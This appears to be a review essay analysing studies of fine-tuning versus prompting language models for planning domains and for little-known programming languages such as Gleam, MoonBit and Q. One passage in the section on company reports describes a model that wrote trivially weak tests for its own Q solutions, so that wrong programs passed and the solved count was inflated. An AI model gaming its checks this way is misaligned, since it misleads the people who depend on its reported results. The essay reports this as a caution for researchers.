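With three-letter names, the prompted model beat the fine-tuned one in every class. Two-character names hurt performance the least. They followed the same pattern as the training names, but in combinations that CodeT5 had not seen. The original Plansformer had a similar weakness. When Pallagani and colleagues tested it on another group's Blocksworld problems, which call a block "a" instead of "b1", it solved 66%, compared with 90% of its own test problems.

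The prompted model, code-davinci-02, has exactly the same percentages on thousands of renamed problems as in the earlier experiment, which is suspicious. It may well cope with new names, since it can copy them from the prompt, but its output is slightly random at a temperature of 0.2, so identical scores would be a remarkable coincidence. Pallagani and colleagues may have reused the earlier figures instead of measuring them again.

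CodeT5's fine-tuning data contained little evidence that names are arbitrary. The rule "copy the name of the block on top" and the rule "write whichever of b1 to b5 is on top" produce the same answer on every training example, and give different answers only when a block has another name. Pallagani and colleagues found that with three-letter names, the model began to confuse objects with actions.

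The symbol table works because renaming doesn't change a planning problem. Let σ be a one-to-one translation from the new names to familiar ones. A plan solves problem P exactly when the translated plan solves the translated problem σ(P), so one can translate the problem, run the model and translate its answer back:

```
plan for P = σ⁻¹( model( σ(P) ) )
```

This recovers almost all of the original score, which shows that the model could still solve these problems. It could not treat a name as a placeholder, but a few lines of ordinary code can make up for that. Rossetti and colleagues built the same fix into PlanGPT, which replaces any unknown object with an unused object of the same type from its fixed vocabulary.

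A symbol table needs a familiar name for every object, so a model trained on five blocks has no name for a sixth. The table also can't translate a new domain into an old one unless the two have the same structure. The structure did match when Huang and colleagues tested their model on Blocksworld and Logistics, two domains it had trained on, with misleading words in place of the names of actions, predicates and objects. The model solved none of the problems and produced no executable plans, often repeating irrelevant actions from its training domains. A symbol table covering all those names would have turned the problems back into ones it could solve.

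### What a new domain costs

For the third test in the follow-up, Pallagani and colleagues used ten problems from each of three new domains: Childsnack, Depots and Satellite. Neither model solved any of the problems. The prompt for code-davinci-02 contained a solved example from one of the six training domains, so the prompted model had no example from the new domain either.

The two models failed in different ways. In a sample problem from Logistics, where trucks and airplanes deliver packages, CodeT5's plan included a step that flew a truck and another, "load-airplane driver0 l0", that used a driver from Driverlog, one of its training domains. Code-davinci-02 used the right actions and objects but combined them into a plan that didn't work. Fine-tuning seems to have made CodeT5 worse at using the vocabulary a problem provides.

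Plansformer had already failed this test in 2022, when none of its single-domain models could solve problems from the other domains. Pallagani and colleagues then trained the Blocksworld model further on each of the other domains, using 500 to 14,400 problems. With 2,000 problems, it produced about half as many correct plans as a model trained on that domain's full set, which would be roughly 42% for Hanoi. With 14,400, it solved 97.05% of Hanoi problems and found a shortest plan for 95.22%. These figures, which appear in the paper's abstract, come from a model trained on 28,800 problems in total. The model trained only on Hanoi solved 84.97%.

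Pallagani and colleagues attribute the improvement to transfer learning, noting that plans in Blocksworld and Hanoi are similar. But the Blocksworld model also exceeded 90% in Driverlog after the same amount of further training, compared with 76.56% for the model trained on Driverlog alone. That gain is larger than the one in Hanoi, even though driving trucks has little in common with stacking blocks. The extra training may have made the model better at reading the input format and writing plans. A model trained on Hanoi for twice as long would have been a useful control.

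This evidence suggests that fine-tuning a model for a new domain takes between a few thousand and 14,400 solved problems. The computing needed is modest. At Fast Downward's average speed, generating 14,400 optimal plans takes about 41 hours on a single machine, and in the follow-up each model took less than 2.5 hours to fine-tune on one GPU. The harder requirement is having a formal description of the domain and a planner that can already solve its problems.

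### Training on more domains

Training on only one domain does little to encourage a model to learn anything general about planning, so the natural next step is to train on many domains and test on others. Huang and colleagues held out two domains, Hanoi and Storage, from the eight-domain training described above. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on ten domains from a 2023 planning competition and held out Rover and Briefcase. They generated 4,000 problems per domain, a fifth of them for validation, and gave the model the full PDDL files.

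| Test | Training domains | Correct, same domains (%) | Held-out domains | Correct, held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallagani and colleagues, CodeT5 | 6 | 90 to 98 | 3 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | 8 | 99.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Belcamino and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 82.9 | 2 | 0 |

The newer success rates of zero are much stronger evidence than the one from 2023. A model that can solve a few per cent of problems could easily fail all thirty in the 2023 test, but Belcamino and colleagues used 500. All three models are small by current standards, though, and ten domains may be too few to make one general method easier to learn than ten separate methods. Belcamino and colleagues accept both limitations and draw conclusions only about this setting.

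They also gave every training problem its own random names for actions, predicates, objects and types, so the model could not rely on memorised names. The model still averaged 71.4% in its training domains when tested the same way, including 100% in Blocksworld, but again solved no problems in Rover or Briefcase. Dependence on names is therefore not the only obstacle to planning in a new domain. The model could still have recognised each of the ten domains by its structure and applied what it had learned about that domain.

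Belcamino and colleagues interpret the drop from 82.9% to 71.4% with random names as evidence that the model relied on names. They draw a similar conclusion about formatting from another run, in which removing timestamps and brackets from the plans lowered the average to 72.2%. Each conclusion rests largely on one domain. With random names, Maintenance fell from 98% to zero, which accounts for 9.8 of the 11.5 points lost. Most of the 10.7 points lost with the simpler format came from Blocksworld, which fell from 90% to 4% and so lowered the average by 8.6 points. Blocksworld was unstable even in the standard format, scoring 96%, 50% and 90% after successive passes through the data, and each result comes from one training run.

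### Legal plans that miss the goal

On the held-out domains, Belcamino and colleagues' model mostly wrote correct PDDL actions that seldom violated preconditions. But its plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned something general about following a domain's rules, but not how to choose among the actions they allow.

Huang and colleagues counted executable plans, in which every action is legal, separately from correct ones. On the held-out domains, 20.1% of their basic model's plans were executable. Shuffling the order of the rules and facts in the training problems raised this to 75.5%. When they also trained the model to write out each action's preconditions and effects, every plan was executable, but none reached its goal.

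Huang and colleagues call the gain in executability progress, and it is, but executable plans are easy to produce in some domains. In the Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk can always move to another peg, so a plan that only moves it back and forth is executable. Huang and colleagues counted only plans with more than three actions, which excludes empty plans but not longer ones that get no closer to the goal.

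PlanGPT shows the same limit. Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues, in *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation*, added a validator that checks plans as PlanGPT generates them. PlanGPT uses beam search, keeping the ten most probable partial plans at each step. As soon as one of them contains an action with an unmet precondition, the validator sets that plan's probability to zero and another continuation takes its place. This raised the share of solved problems from 63.7% to 79.5% in Logistics, from 80.4% to 87.8% in Driverlog and from 91.0% to 97.3% in Depots.

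With the validator, no finished plan contained an illegal action, so the remaining failures were plans that missed the goal. In Logistics, the number of these failures rose from 1,126 to 1,360, presumably because some plans that would have broken a rule now stayed legal but still didn't reach the goal. Huang and colleagues criticise the original PlanGPT evaluation for using test problems similar to the training problems, and the same criticism applies to the validator tests. The validator makes PlanGPT more reliable in domains it was trained on, but a new domain still requires a new model.

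Reinforcement learning looks better suited to the problem, because it can reward reaching the goal. Huang and colleagues gave their model full reward for a correct plan and partial reward for an incorrect one, based on the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with a reference plan. They trained on a tenth of the long problems, all from familiar domains, and success on the other long problems rose from 34.8% to 41.5%. On the held-out domains it rose from zero to 12.5%. This is the best sign of transfer in these experiments, but it is fragile. The 12.5% is an average over two domains and could come entirely from one of them, Hanoi. When they applied the same method to a model trained to mark and retract its own mistakes, that model solved no problems in either domain.

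Belcamino and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using VAL to check the plans. They first had to fine-tune the model on example plans, because the untrained model rarely earned any reward. The trained model scored 78.1% in the training domains and zero on Rover and Briefcase. The reward may have been part of the problem, since it gave a small bonus to legal plans that missed the goal. The smaller model could also explain the difference.

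### Teaching the reasoning steps

In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain the actions in a plan as well as write them. In the first phase, the models learned from correct and deliberately broken plans, each with an explanation of which preconditions held and what each action changed. In the second phase, the models wrote their own plans as chains of states and actions. VAL checked every step, and the researchers trained the models on the feedback for up to 15 rounds.

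Llama-3-8B's success rate rose from 28% to 94% in Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% in Logistics, and from 1% to 64% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names. Feedback that explained an error worked better than feedback that only reported one, by 15 points in Mystery Blocksworld and by 5 and 7 points in the other two.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the method generalises across domains, and they describe the test domains as unseen. But they don't list the training domains, and the example prompts they provide are all from Blocksworld. The 64% is impressive if Mystery Blocksworld was absent from training, given that Huang and colleagues' model scored zero on a similar test. If it was present, the 64% only shows good performance on familiar problems. Improvement in all three domains doesn't establish whether Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data, because training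 on all three would also produce that improvement.

The explanations also seem to have been checked less than the plans. One sample training text corrects a broken plan for putting A on B and B on C, starting with all three blocks on the table. Its "correct sequence" is to pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B and stack it on C, which fails at the third action because A is on top of B.

*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports much better transfer. Its fine-tuned model chooses which of 21 specialised agents should work on the problem next, and Fast Downward, a conventional planner, searches for the plan. When the researchers held out four of their eleven domains and retrained on the other seven, success on the held-out domains stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of the results on familiar ones. The largest drops were again in domains with disguised names. Deciding what to repair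 in a problem description probably varies less between domains than deciding which block to move, and Fast Downward does the part that failed to transfer in the other experiments.

### If the domain never changes

One could reply to all these failures that many users don't need a general planner. A warehouse has the same actions every day, so a model that plans only for that warehouse would be good enough. This is a fair reply to the failures on new domains and names, because the training is affordable and a symbol table takes care of the names.

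This argument is less convincing when problems get larger. A warehouse can receive more orders than usual, and Huang and colleagues' model went from nearly perfect to mostly wrong on longer plans in the same domains. The user would have to train on problems as large as any that might come up, and obtain plans for them. Training on a domain doesn't guarantee good results there either. Belcamino and colleagues' model trained on the Satellite domain but solved only 16% of its problems. A real warehouse will also change its rules now and then. These experiments don't show how a model handles one new action, because they tested either the same domain or an entirely different one.

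The more basic difficulty is that such a user already has a planner, because it produced the training data. *Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-based Planning Policies* (Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues) compared PlanGPT with LPG, the planner whose solutions it had learned from. With five minutes per problem, LPG solved more problems in six of eight domains, by at most five percentage points except in Logistics, where it solved 99.9% and PlanGPT 77.3%. The two tied in Blocksworld, and PlanGPT won only in Floortile, by 99.6% to 93.5%. Even with a limit of ten seconds, PlanGPT had no clear advantage in any domain. The comparison may favour LPG, which had also solved the problems used to build the test sets, but PlanGPT ran on a powerful GPU while LPG ran on an ordinary processor.

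Fine-tuning for one fixed planning domain makes most sense when the user needs answers faster than a planner can give them and can check each one before acting on it. The argument for a specialised model is stronger for tasks that have no conventional solver, such as writing programs in a company's private language. But without a solver to produce thousands of correct answers for training, the examples have to come from people or existing code.

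## New and private programming languages: one model, several treatments

A company that wants to teach a model its private programming language usually has only the code its staff have written, and perhaps a manual. Giagnorio and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around this situation. They tried several methods on the same model, whereas the early planning studies mostly compared prompting one model with training another.

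Outside researchers can't access private code, so Giagnorio and colleagues used two young public languages. Gleam is a functional language with strict type checking, designed for programs that run many tasks at once. MoonBit is a general-purpose language for cloud and edge computing. They call both "no-resource" languages, meaning that almost no public code in them existed before the models' training cutoff. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 Gleam repositories and 400 MoonBit ones, compared with 22,200 for Racket, the rarest of the five "low-resource" languages in the same experiments. Only seven of the MoonBit repositories existed before March 2024.

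### What the models could do without help

Each test problem gives the model a description and the first line of a function, with its name and input types, and the model has to write the rest. Of the problems, 154 come from HumanEval, a set of exercises by Chen and colleagues, and 355 come from MBPP, a similar collection of basic problems. The other 227 are harder. Giagnorio and colleagues took them from a benchmark covering 40 languages and named this set McEval-Hard. ChatGPT drafted the Gleam and MoonBit versions, and two of the researchers corrected them. Gleam's creator checked 50 problems and found no major errors.

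Four models attempted every problem ten times with no examples or documentation. On average they solved 79% of the problems in Python and Java, 62% in the low-resource languages and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit. Even the 9% overstates the models' ability in those two languages, because some of the problems are trivial. For one, which is to compute the volume of a cube, the first line is provided and the model only has to write `return l * l * l`, which is also correct in Java and Rust. On the hard set, no model solved much more than 1% in either Gleam or MoonBit.

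These models could solve many of the hard problems in some languages. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B Instruct, an open code model, solved 70.6% of them in Python, 33.0% in Racket and 0.4% in Gleam. The amount of public code doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. GPT-4o did better in Lua than in R on all three sets, although R has nearly twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python helped.

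### Prompts, fine-tuning and further pretraining

Giagnorio and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. The first contained five solved examples, which a search program picked for their similarity to the problem. The second contained summarised documentation. A small model drafted a plan for the problem, wrote a search query for each step, retrieved five passages per query and summarised them. The third contained a manual that covered everything the benchmark problems required. GPT-4.1 condensed it from the official documentation, and two of the researchers checked it for accuracy.

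For fine-tuning, the researchers extracted functions with written descriptions from public repositories, 13,534 in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit. The data for further pretraining, which included whole files and the documentation, had about 8 times as many tokens as the fine-tuning data for Gleam and 27 times as many for MoonBit. To keep the test problems out of the training data, the researchers deleted files containing a function with the same name as one in the benchmarks, and looked for eight-token sequences that the training data shared with the benchmarks.

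They fine-tuned the instruct version of the model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They did the further pretraining on the base version, which only continues text, because earlier research had found that this kind of training damages a model's ability to follow instructions. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B:

| Treatment | Gleam: HumanEval / MBPP / hard (%) | MoonBit: HumanEval / MBPP / hard (%) |
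|---|---|---|
| No help (instruct) | 6.49 / 9.83 / 0.40 | 11.04 / 17.80 / 0.88 |
| Manual in the prompt (instruct) | 15.58 / 25.07 / 1.76 | 32.47 / 39.44 / 6.61 |
| Fine-tuning (instruct) | 24.74 / 34.03 / 3.04 | 34.74 / 37.38 / 10.93 |
| Further pretraining (base) | 32.99 / 47.35 / 12.47 | 41.62 / 44.76 / 25.86 |
| Further pretraining plus instruct difference | 56.23 / 53.83 / 26.08 | 50.71 / 53.04 / 32.60 |

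Adding five examples or retrieved documentation to the prompt raised the score on the hard Gleam problems to only about 1%. Fine-tuning raised it to 3%, but most of the improvement came from further pretraining and from the last step in the table, which performs arithmetic on the model's weights.

Giagnorio and colleagues attribute the advantage of further pretraining over fine-tuning to the larger amount of data. This is plausible, but the amount can't explain everything. The model was trained on half as many tokens of MoonBit as of Gleam, yet solved twice as many hard problems in MoonBit. MoonBit's resemblance to Rust may have helped, and so may its documentation, which is about six times as long as Gleam's. Running further pretraining on only as many tokens as fine-tuning had would be a useful control. Without that, it's hard to tell whether the model benefited from more code or from seeing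 whole files, where imports, type definitions and calls appear together.

### Adding one model's training to another

After further pretraining, the base model knew some Gleam but could not follow instructions. Training it to do so would be expensive, and developers seldom publish the data they use for this. Giagnorio and colleagues instead borrowed a method from research on natural language. The developer of Qwen has published both the base and the instruct version, so one can subtract the first from the second, weight by weight, and add the result to the model that has learned Gleam:

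```
difference = instruct - base
new model  = base trained on Gleam + difference
```

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruct model and 0.46 after training on Gleam. The instruct weight is 0.03 higher than the base weight, and adding that difference to the Gleam-trained weight gives 0.49 in the new model. The calculation needs no further training and runs on an ordinary processor.

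Because the further pretraining used LoRA, the result has a simpler description. With the settings here, the change that LoRA adds to a weight matrix, (α/r)BA, is 2BA. Substituting this for the Gleam training gives

```
new model = (base + 2BA) + (instruct - base)
          = instruct + 2BA
```

The base version's weights cancel out, so the new model is the instruct model plus an adapter that learned Gleam on a different version of the same network. The fine-tuned model is also the instruct model plus a LoRA change, with the same rank and scaling. The new model solves 26.08% of the hard Gleam problems and the fine-tuned model solves 3.04%, so the format of the weight change can't explain the poor fine-tuning result. The two adapters differ in their training data and in the version of the model they were trained on. The new model's result also shows that a low-rank change can teach a model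 a good deal of a language it has hardly seen, which Hu and colleagues' original LoRA experiments did not settle.

Two weight changes are not guaranteed to work together, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights and each change can interfere with the other. Here, adding them improved 11 of 12 scores across two models, two languages and three sets of problems. The exception was Qwen 3 8B on the hard MoonBit problems, where the score stayed at about 20%.

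Giagnorio and colleagues describe the difference as the model's ability to follow instructions. It probably also includes problem-solving ability, since developers train instruct models to solve problems too, and the instruct version of Qwen 3 is a reasoning model. Part of the jump from 12% to 26% may therefore come from better general programming ability, which the model could apply in Gleam once it had learned the language.

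The adapted model scores 32.6% on the hard MoonBit problems, about the same as the original model's score in Racket but far below its own 70.6% in Python. The method also requires open weights and a published base version. Qwen 3 32B has no public base version, so Giagnorio and colleagues had to use Qwen 3 8B instead.

### Mostly grammar errors

In the early planning tests, the prompted models mostly wrote real actions in orders that didn't work. In Gleam and MoonBit, they mostly failed to write valid code at all. About two thirds of GPT-4o's failures broke the language's grammar, and for o3-mini on Gleam the share was up to 90%. In the better-known languages it was typically below 10%, except in Java, where it was about 30%. (The kind of error also varies between the odd languages in EsoLang-Bench.)

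Fixing the grammar errors would not have been enough, though. GPT-4o solved 0.97% of the hard Gleam problems. If two thirds of its failures on that set were grammar errors, about a third of its programs followed the grammar, and only about 3% of those were correct. Giagnorio and colleagues count any program that parses but fails as a semantic error, which presumably includes calling a library function that doesn't exist, so some of these errors may come from not knowing Gleam rather than from bad reasoning.

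Five examples in the prompt reduced grammar errors by 15%, and retrieved documentation reduced them by 9%. On Gleam, most failures were still grammar errors when the prompt included examples. After fine-tuning or further pretraining, grammar errors made up less than 20% of failures in every case. Training on thousands of functions evidently teaches these models a grammar better than showing them a few does. This is a much more specific advantage of training than the planning comparisons could establish.

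In MoonBit, adding the instruct difference cut the 32B model's grammar errors from 645 to 171 but raised the 8B model's from 545 to 1,863. Going by the 8B model's scores, grammar errors rose from about 11% of its failures to about 40%. The model still solved more problems overall, but on HumanEval the share of individual tests it passed fell slightly, because a program that doesn't parse fails every test. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the 8B model had too little capacity to retain the language's grammar while improving at the task. A simpler possibility is that the two weight changes interfered with each other more in that model.

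### How good could the prompts have been?

The manual was a test of whether the prompts had left out the right information. Giagnorio and colleagues wrote it with the test problems in hand, which gave it an unfair advantage, and they describe it as an approximate upper bound on what prompting can achieve. In MoonBit, it nearly matched fine-tuning on HumanEval and slightly beat it on MBPP. In Gleam, it scored about nine points lower than fine-tuning on both sets. It helped little with the hard problems in either language.

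But prompting with the manual gives an upper bound for one model at most. With five example functions in the prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved about 39% of HumanEval, 46% of MBPP and 12% of the hard set in MoonBit. It beat both Qwen 2.5 Coder with the manual and the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder on all three sets. A fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B scored 35%, 42% and 13%, which is below o3-mini on the two easier sets and about a point above it on the hard one. Without examples, o3-mini solved only 1.1% of the hard problems, so the examples helped it a fair amount.

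Nothing similar happened in Gleam, where GPT-4o with five examples solved 1.23% of the hard problems. Giagnorio and colleagues point out that MoonBit's designers meant it to be easy for language models. They also suggest that examples help more in a language with less public code, but without help the models did no worse in MoonBit than in Gleam, so this explanation is less convincing.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The training data for GPT-4o and o3-mini end in October 2023. Newer models may well benefit more from prompting, as o3-mini did in MoonBit, and an agent could also compile its code and correct the errors. But repeating the test on a new model would not test this properly, because its training data probably include a good deal of Gleam. A proper test would need a private language or one newer than the model.

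### Familiar libraries and rare designs

Training has a less consistent advantage when the model already knows the language. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen, 2026) adapted two small code models to three areas of Python programming: general exercises, machine learning with the scikit-learn library, and image processing with OpenCV. GPT-4o wrote over 20,000 exercises with solutions for each area, for about $374 in total. The paper compares training the models on these exercises with LoRA to putting three of them in the prompt, either chosen in advance or retrieved for their similarity to the problem.

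| Method | StarCoder-1B: Python / scikit-learn / OpenCV (%) | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B: Python / scikit-learn / OpenCV (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 16.0 / 13.2 / 0 | 30.5 / 32.9 / 20 |
| Three examples | 14.6 / 3.9 / 10 | 39.0 / 28.9 / 0 |
| Three retrieved examples | 14.0 / 4.6 / 0 | 39.6 / 29.6 / 20 |
| LoRA | 18.3 / 20.4 / 20 | 38.4 / 33.9 / 50 |

Freire and colleagues conclude that LoRA is the most reliable method. It is the only one that improved every score, but some of the gains are only a few problems. The OpenCV test has ten problems, so DeepSeekCoder's rise from 20% to 50% means three more problems solved. On scikit-learn, its gain is one or two problems out of 152. On general Python, retrieved examples beat LoRA by two problems.

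The clearest result is that examples made both models' scikit-learn code look more like the reference solutions but work less often. With retrieved examples, StarCoder's similarity to the references rose by almost 12 points and its success rate fell by almost 9. Models of this size may copy the look of an example without identifying which parts apply. The training solutions may also contain mistakes, since Freire and colleagues checked that they parsed and that the library functions existed, but not that they gave the right answers.

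Another experiment compares familiar and rare material directly, although its task is to predict numbers rather than write code. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-weight model to predict measurements such as a program's memory use from its code, and a neural network's accuracy from a text description of its design. They scored the model by rank correlation, which is 1 if it puts all the test items in the right order and about 0 if its ordering is random.

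They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 more examples of one kind at a time. This made the model worse on familiar programming languages, where the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.60 for C++ and from 0.64 to 0.45 for Python. For two rare families of network designs, which together made up 0.08% of the original training data, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.52 and from 0.05 to 0.50.

Akhauri and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its general ability when it was fine-tuned on a single language. A more specific explanation is that fine-tuning may have overwritten what the model had learned about particular problems. The data for these languages don't include the programs' inputs, so the model has to rely on what it learned from other solutions to the same problem, and 1,000 examples can cover at most a quarter of the roughly 4,000 problems. Under either explanation, a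 little extra training is more useful when the model has little existing knowledge or ability to lose. However, the rare designs were not completely absent from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 examples would be enough for something entirely new.

Akhauri and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the same prediction tasks with up to about 50 solved examples in the prompt. GPT-5 improved with more examples but stayed below the small trained model on all four datasets. The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on far more data than fits in a prompt. The longest prompts had about 270,000 tokens and cost about 31 cents each, excluding output. A prompt that long could hold all of Gleam's documentation, which is about 100,000 tokens. Giagnorio and colleagues gave their models only retrieved passages or a short manual, so they didn't test what a model can do with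 the full documentation.

### Reports from companies

Some companies have published accounts of adapting models to specialised languages. These accounts can show that a method worked at least once, how much data it took and what went wrong. They are weaker evidence that the method was the best choice, because a company has usually put more effort into its own system than into the alternatives, and one language may not resemble another.

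*Technical Report* (2025), from the bank Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect, describes an attempt to teach open models Q, a terse language for querying large databases of market data. Q is public and decades old, so it is rare in training data but not missing from it. General models read Q much better than they wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 translated 90% of the test programs from Q to Python, but wrote a working Q program from a description only 27% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 87% and 3%. The problems came from the coding site LeetCode, so the models may have recognised some of them without understanding every line of Q.

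The team further pretrained Qwen 2.5 models on 1.6 million tokens of Q code and documentation, then fine-tuned them on solved problems. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with a checker that gave a program a reward for each test it passed and a bonus for passing all of them. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, solved 59% of the test problems at the first attempt, 29.5 percentage points more than Opus 4.

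That comparison gave Opus 4 only the plainest prompt. The team also tested models with feedback after each failed attempt, and with a short Q reference and example programs:

| Model | One attempt (%) | Four attempts (%) | Four, with feedback (%) | Four, with feedback, reference and examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.2 | 39.7 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.5 | 31.6 | 41.9 | 68.4 |
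| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, untrained | 6.6 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

With four plain attempts, the trained 32B model scored about 30 points higher than Opus 4, which puts it at roughly 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 68.4% without training on Q, although it had feedback that the trained model did not. So on this test, good prompting came close to full training, but only for the strongest models. The same help did not improve GPT-4.1's score and improved the untrained Qwen's only a little.

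The way the team built the test also favours their models. No collection of Q problems existed, so they had Qwen 2.5 32B translate Python solutions into Q, kept the translations that passed the tests, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. When the model stopped making progress, they dropped the problems it had not solved. Some version of this Qwen model had therefore translated all 678 problems in the final collection, including the 136 test problems. Opus 4 may have been able to solve some of the problems they dropped.

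In the first version of this process, the model wrote the solutions and the tests together, and it learned to write tests so trivial that wrong programs passed. The number of "solved" problems rose quickly until the team inspected them by hand. The team then had the model write solutions and tests separately. Anyone who uses a checker to build training data for a new language faces the same risk, since there are no trusted tests at the start.

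Further pretraining helped much less here than in Gleam. In a trial with a 7-billion-weight model, fine-tuning after further pretraining solved 51 of the 136 problems, while fine-tuning without it solved 63. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference could be partly luck. But the two stages also taught different kinds of Q, since the public code was ordinary Q and the solved problems were translations that kept the structure of Python. The team had the impression that the models often answered general Q questions better before fine-tuning than after. They don't claim that the final models are good at the database queries people actually use Q for, and a high score on this test is little evidence that they are.

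Model size mattered too. According to *Technical Report*, every trained model beat GPT-4.1, even the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights. This contradicts the paper's own results, in which the smallest model scored about 0.3%, compared with 29.5% for Opus 4.

An older comparison from Microsoft favours prompting somewhat more. *A Comparative Study of DSL Code Generation* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024) used a language for automating office work. A program in this language might wait for someone to submit a form and then post a message to a chat. The grammar borrows from JavaScript, but programs call about 700 functions of other services, whose names a general model often gets wrong. The study compared Codex, fine-tuned with LoRA on 67,000 programs, with GPT-4, prompted with 20 retrieved examples and descriptions of the functions used in those examples.

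The two systems produced equally good programs by the researchers' main measure. GPT-4's output failed to parse 5.3 percentage points less often than Codex's, but it invented function names 1.7 points more often. Bassamzadeh and Methani were surprised that GPT-4 learned the grammar better from 20 examples than Codex did from 67,000. GPT-4 was a much stronger model, however, so the result may be due more to the models than to the methods.

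They also report only the differences between the systems, so both could be excellent or both poor. Their main measure, which is similar to ROUGE-L, compares the list of functions the generated program calls with the reference's list. It divides the length of their longest common subsequence by the length of the longer list, and doesn't test whether the program works. If the reference waits for a form and posts a message, a program that also looks up the user's profile in between scores 2/3, whether or not the extra step does harm.

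The functions in such a language change constantly, and a fine-tuned model's training covers only those that existed at the time. A follow-up paper, *Plan with Code* (Bassamzadeh and Methani, 2024), removed from the training data every program that used any of ten chosen functions, then tested both systems on programs that needed them. GPT-4 now scored 7 points higher on similarity and invented slightly fewer function names. But its rate of programs that failed to parse was 12 points higher than the fine-tuned model's, and its rate of invented parameter names was 13 points higher. GPT-4 could look up descriptions of the new functions but had no examples of their use. The fine-tuned model had not been trained on these functions either, but it had learned the grammar from thousands of other programs.

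## Benchmarks of prompted models: planning and esoteric languages

Two recent benchmarks of prompted models gave nearly opposite results for what a model can do without fine-tuning. In the planning test by Corrêa and colleagues, the best model solved 245 of 360 problems, 11 more than the best conventional planner. For EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra asked models to write short programs in five esoteric languages, and no prompted model solved more than 9 of the 80 exercises in any language. Both benchmarks included Google's Gemini 3 models.

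### Planning with frontier models

Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each. Many of these are far larger than the problems in earlier tests of language models. PlanBench, a common test set, has Blocksworld problems with at most 5 blocks and shortest plans of up to 16 actions. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 actions. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, won one of the competition's tracks.

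This table gives the number of problems solved, out of 45 in each domain. "Renamed" means that random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5: original / renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro: original / renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
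| Rovers | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 problems with the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161, DeepSeek-R1 157, GPT-4.1 20 and GPT-3.5 none. The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204.

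Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Maidu comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more problems in total. It solved 25 fewer than Maidu in the other six combined. In Spanner, a worker collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate, so picking up every spanner on the way is a safe rule. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where the same actions repeat. In Rovers, where several vehicles must divide sampling, photography and radio transmissions among themselves, Gemini solved about half as many problems as Maidu.

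Planners also take little enough compute to run side by side. Running all three on every problem would have solved at least 253 problems, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. The word "rival" in the paper's title therefore seems about right, but the claim in its text that the models have surpassed specialised planners is a little strong.

The length of the plans is arguably more impressive than the ranking. GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 actions in Miconic, and the models produced several other correct plans of more than 200 actions. The fine-tuned Qwen2-7B mostly failed when plans were longer than 16 actions.

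The prompt can't explain these results, because GPT-4.1 had the same one and solved only 20 problems. DeepSeek-R1 supports Corrêa and colleagues' view that training for reasoning made the difference. This reasoning model came out in the same year as GPT-4.1 and solved almost eight times as many problems. Such training changes the weights, but nobody had to fine-tune the models on the user's own domain. (Whether the developers included planning problems in the reasoning training is not public.)

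Language models need far more computing resources to plan than conventional planners do. The planners need one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and typically finish within seconds when they succeed. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. They also write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plans, which the test doesn't require.

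### Replacing the names

With random names, GPT-4.1 solved no problems, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer than with the original names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Codex had dropped from 80% to zero in the Dressed domain when the domain's names changed, so the best models now depend much less on what the words mean.

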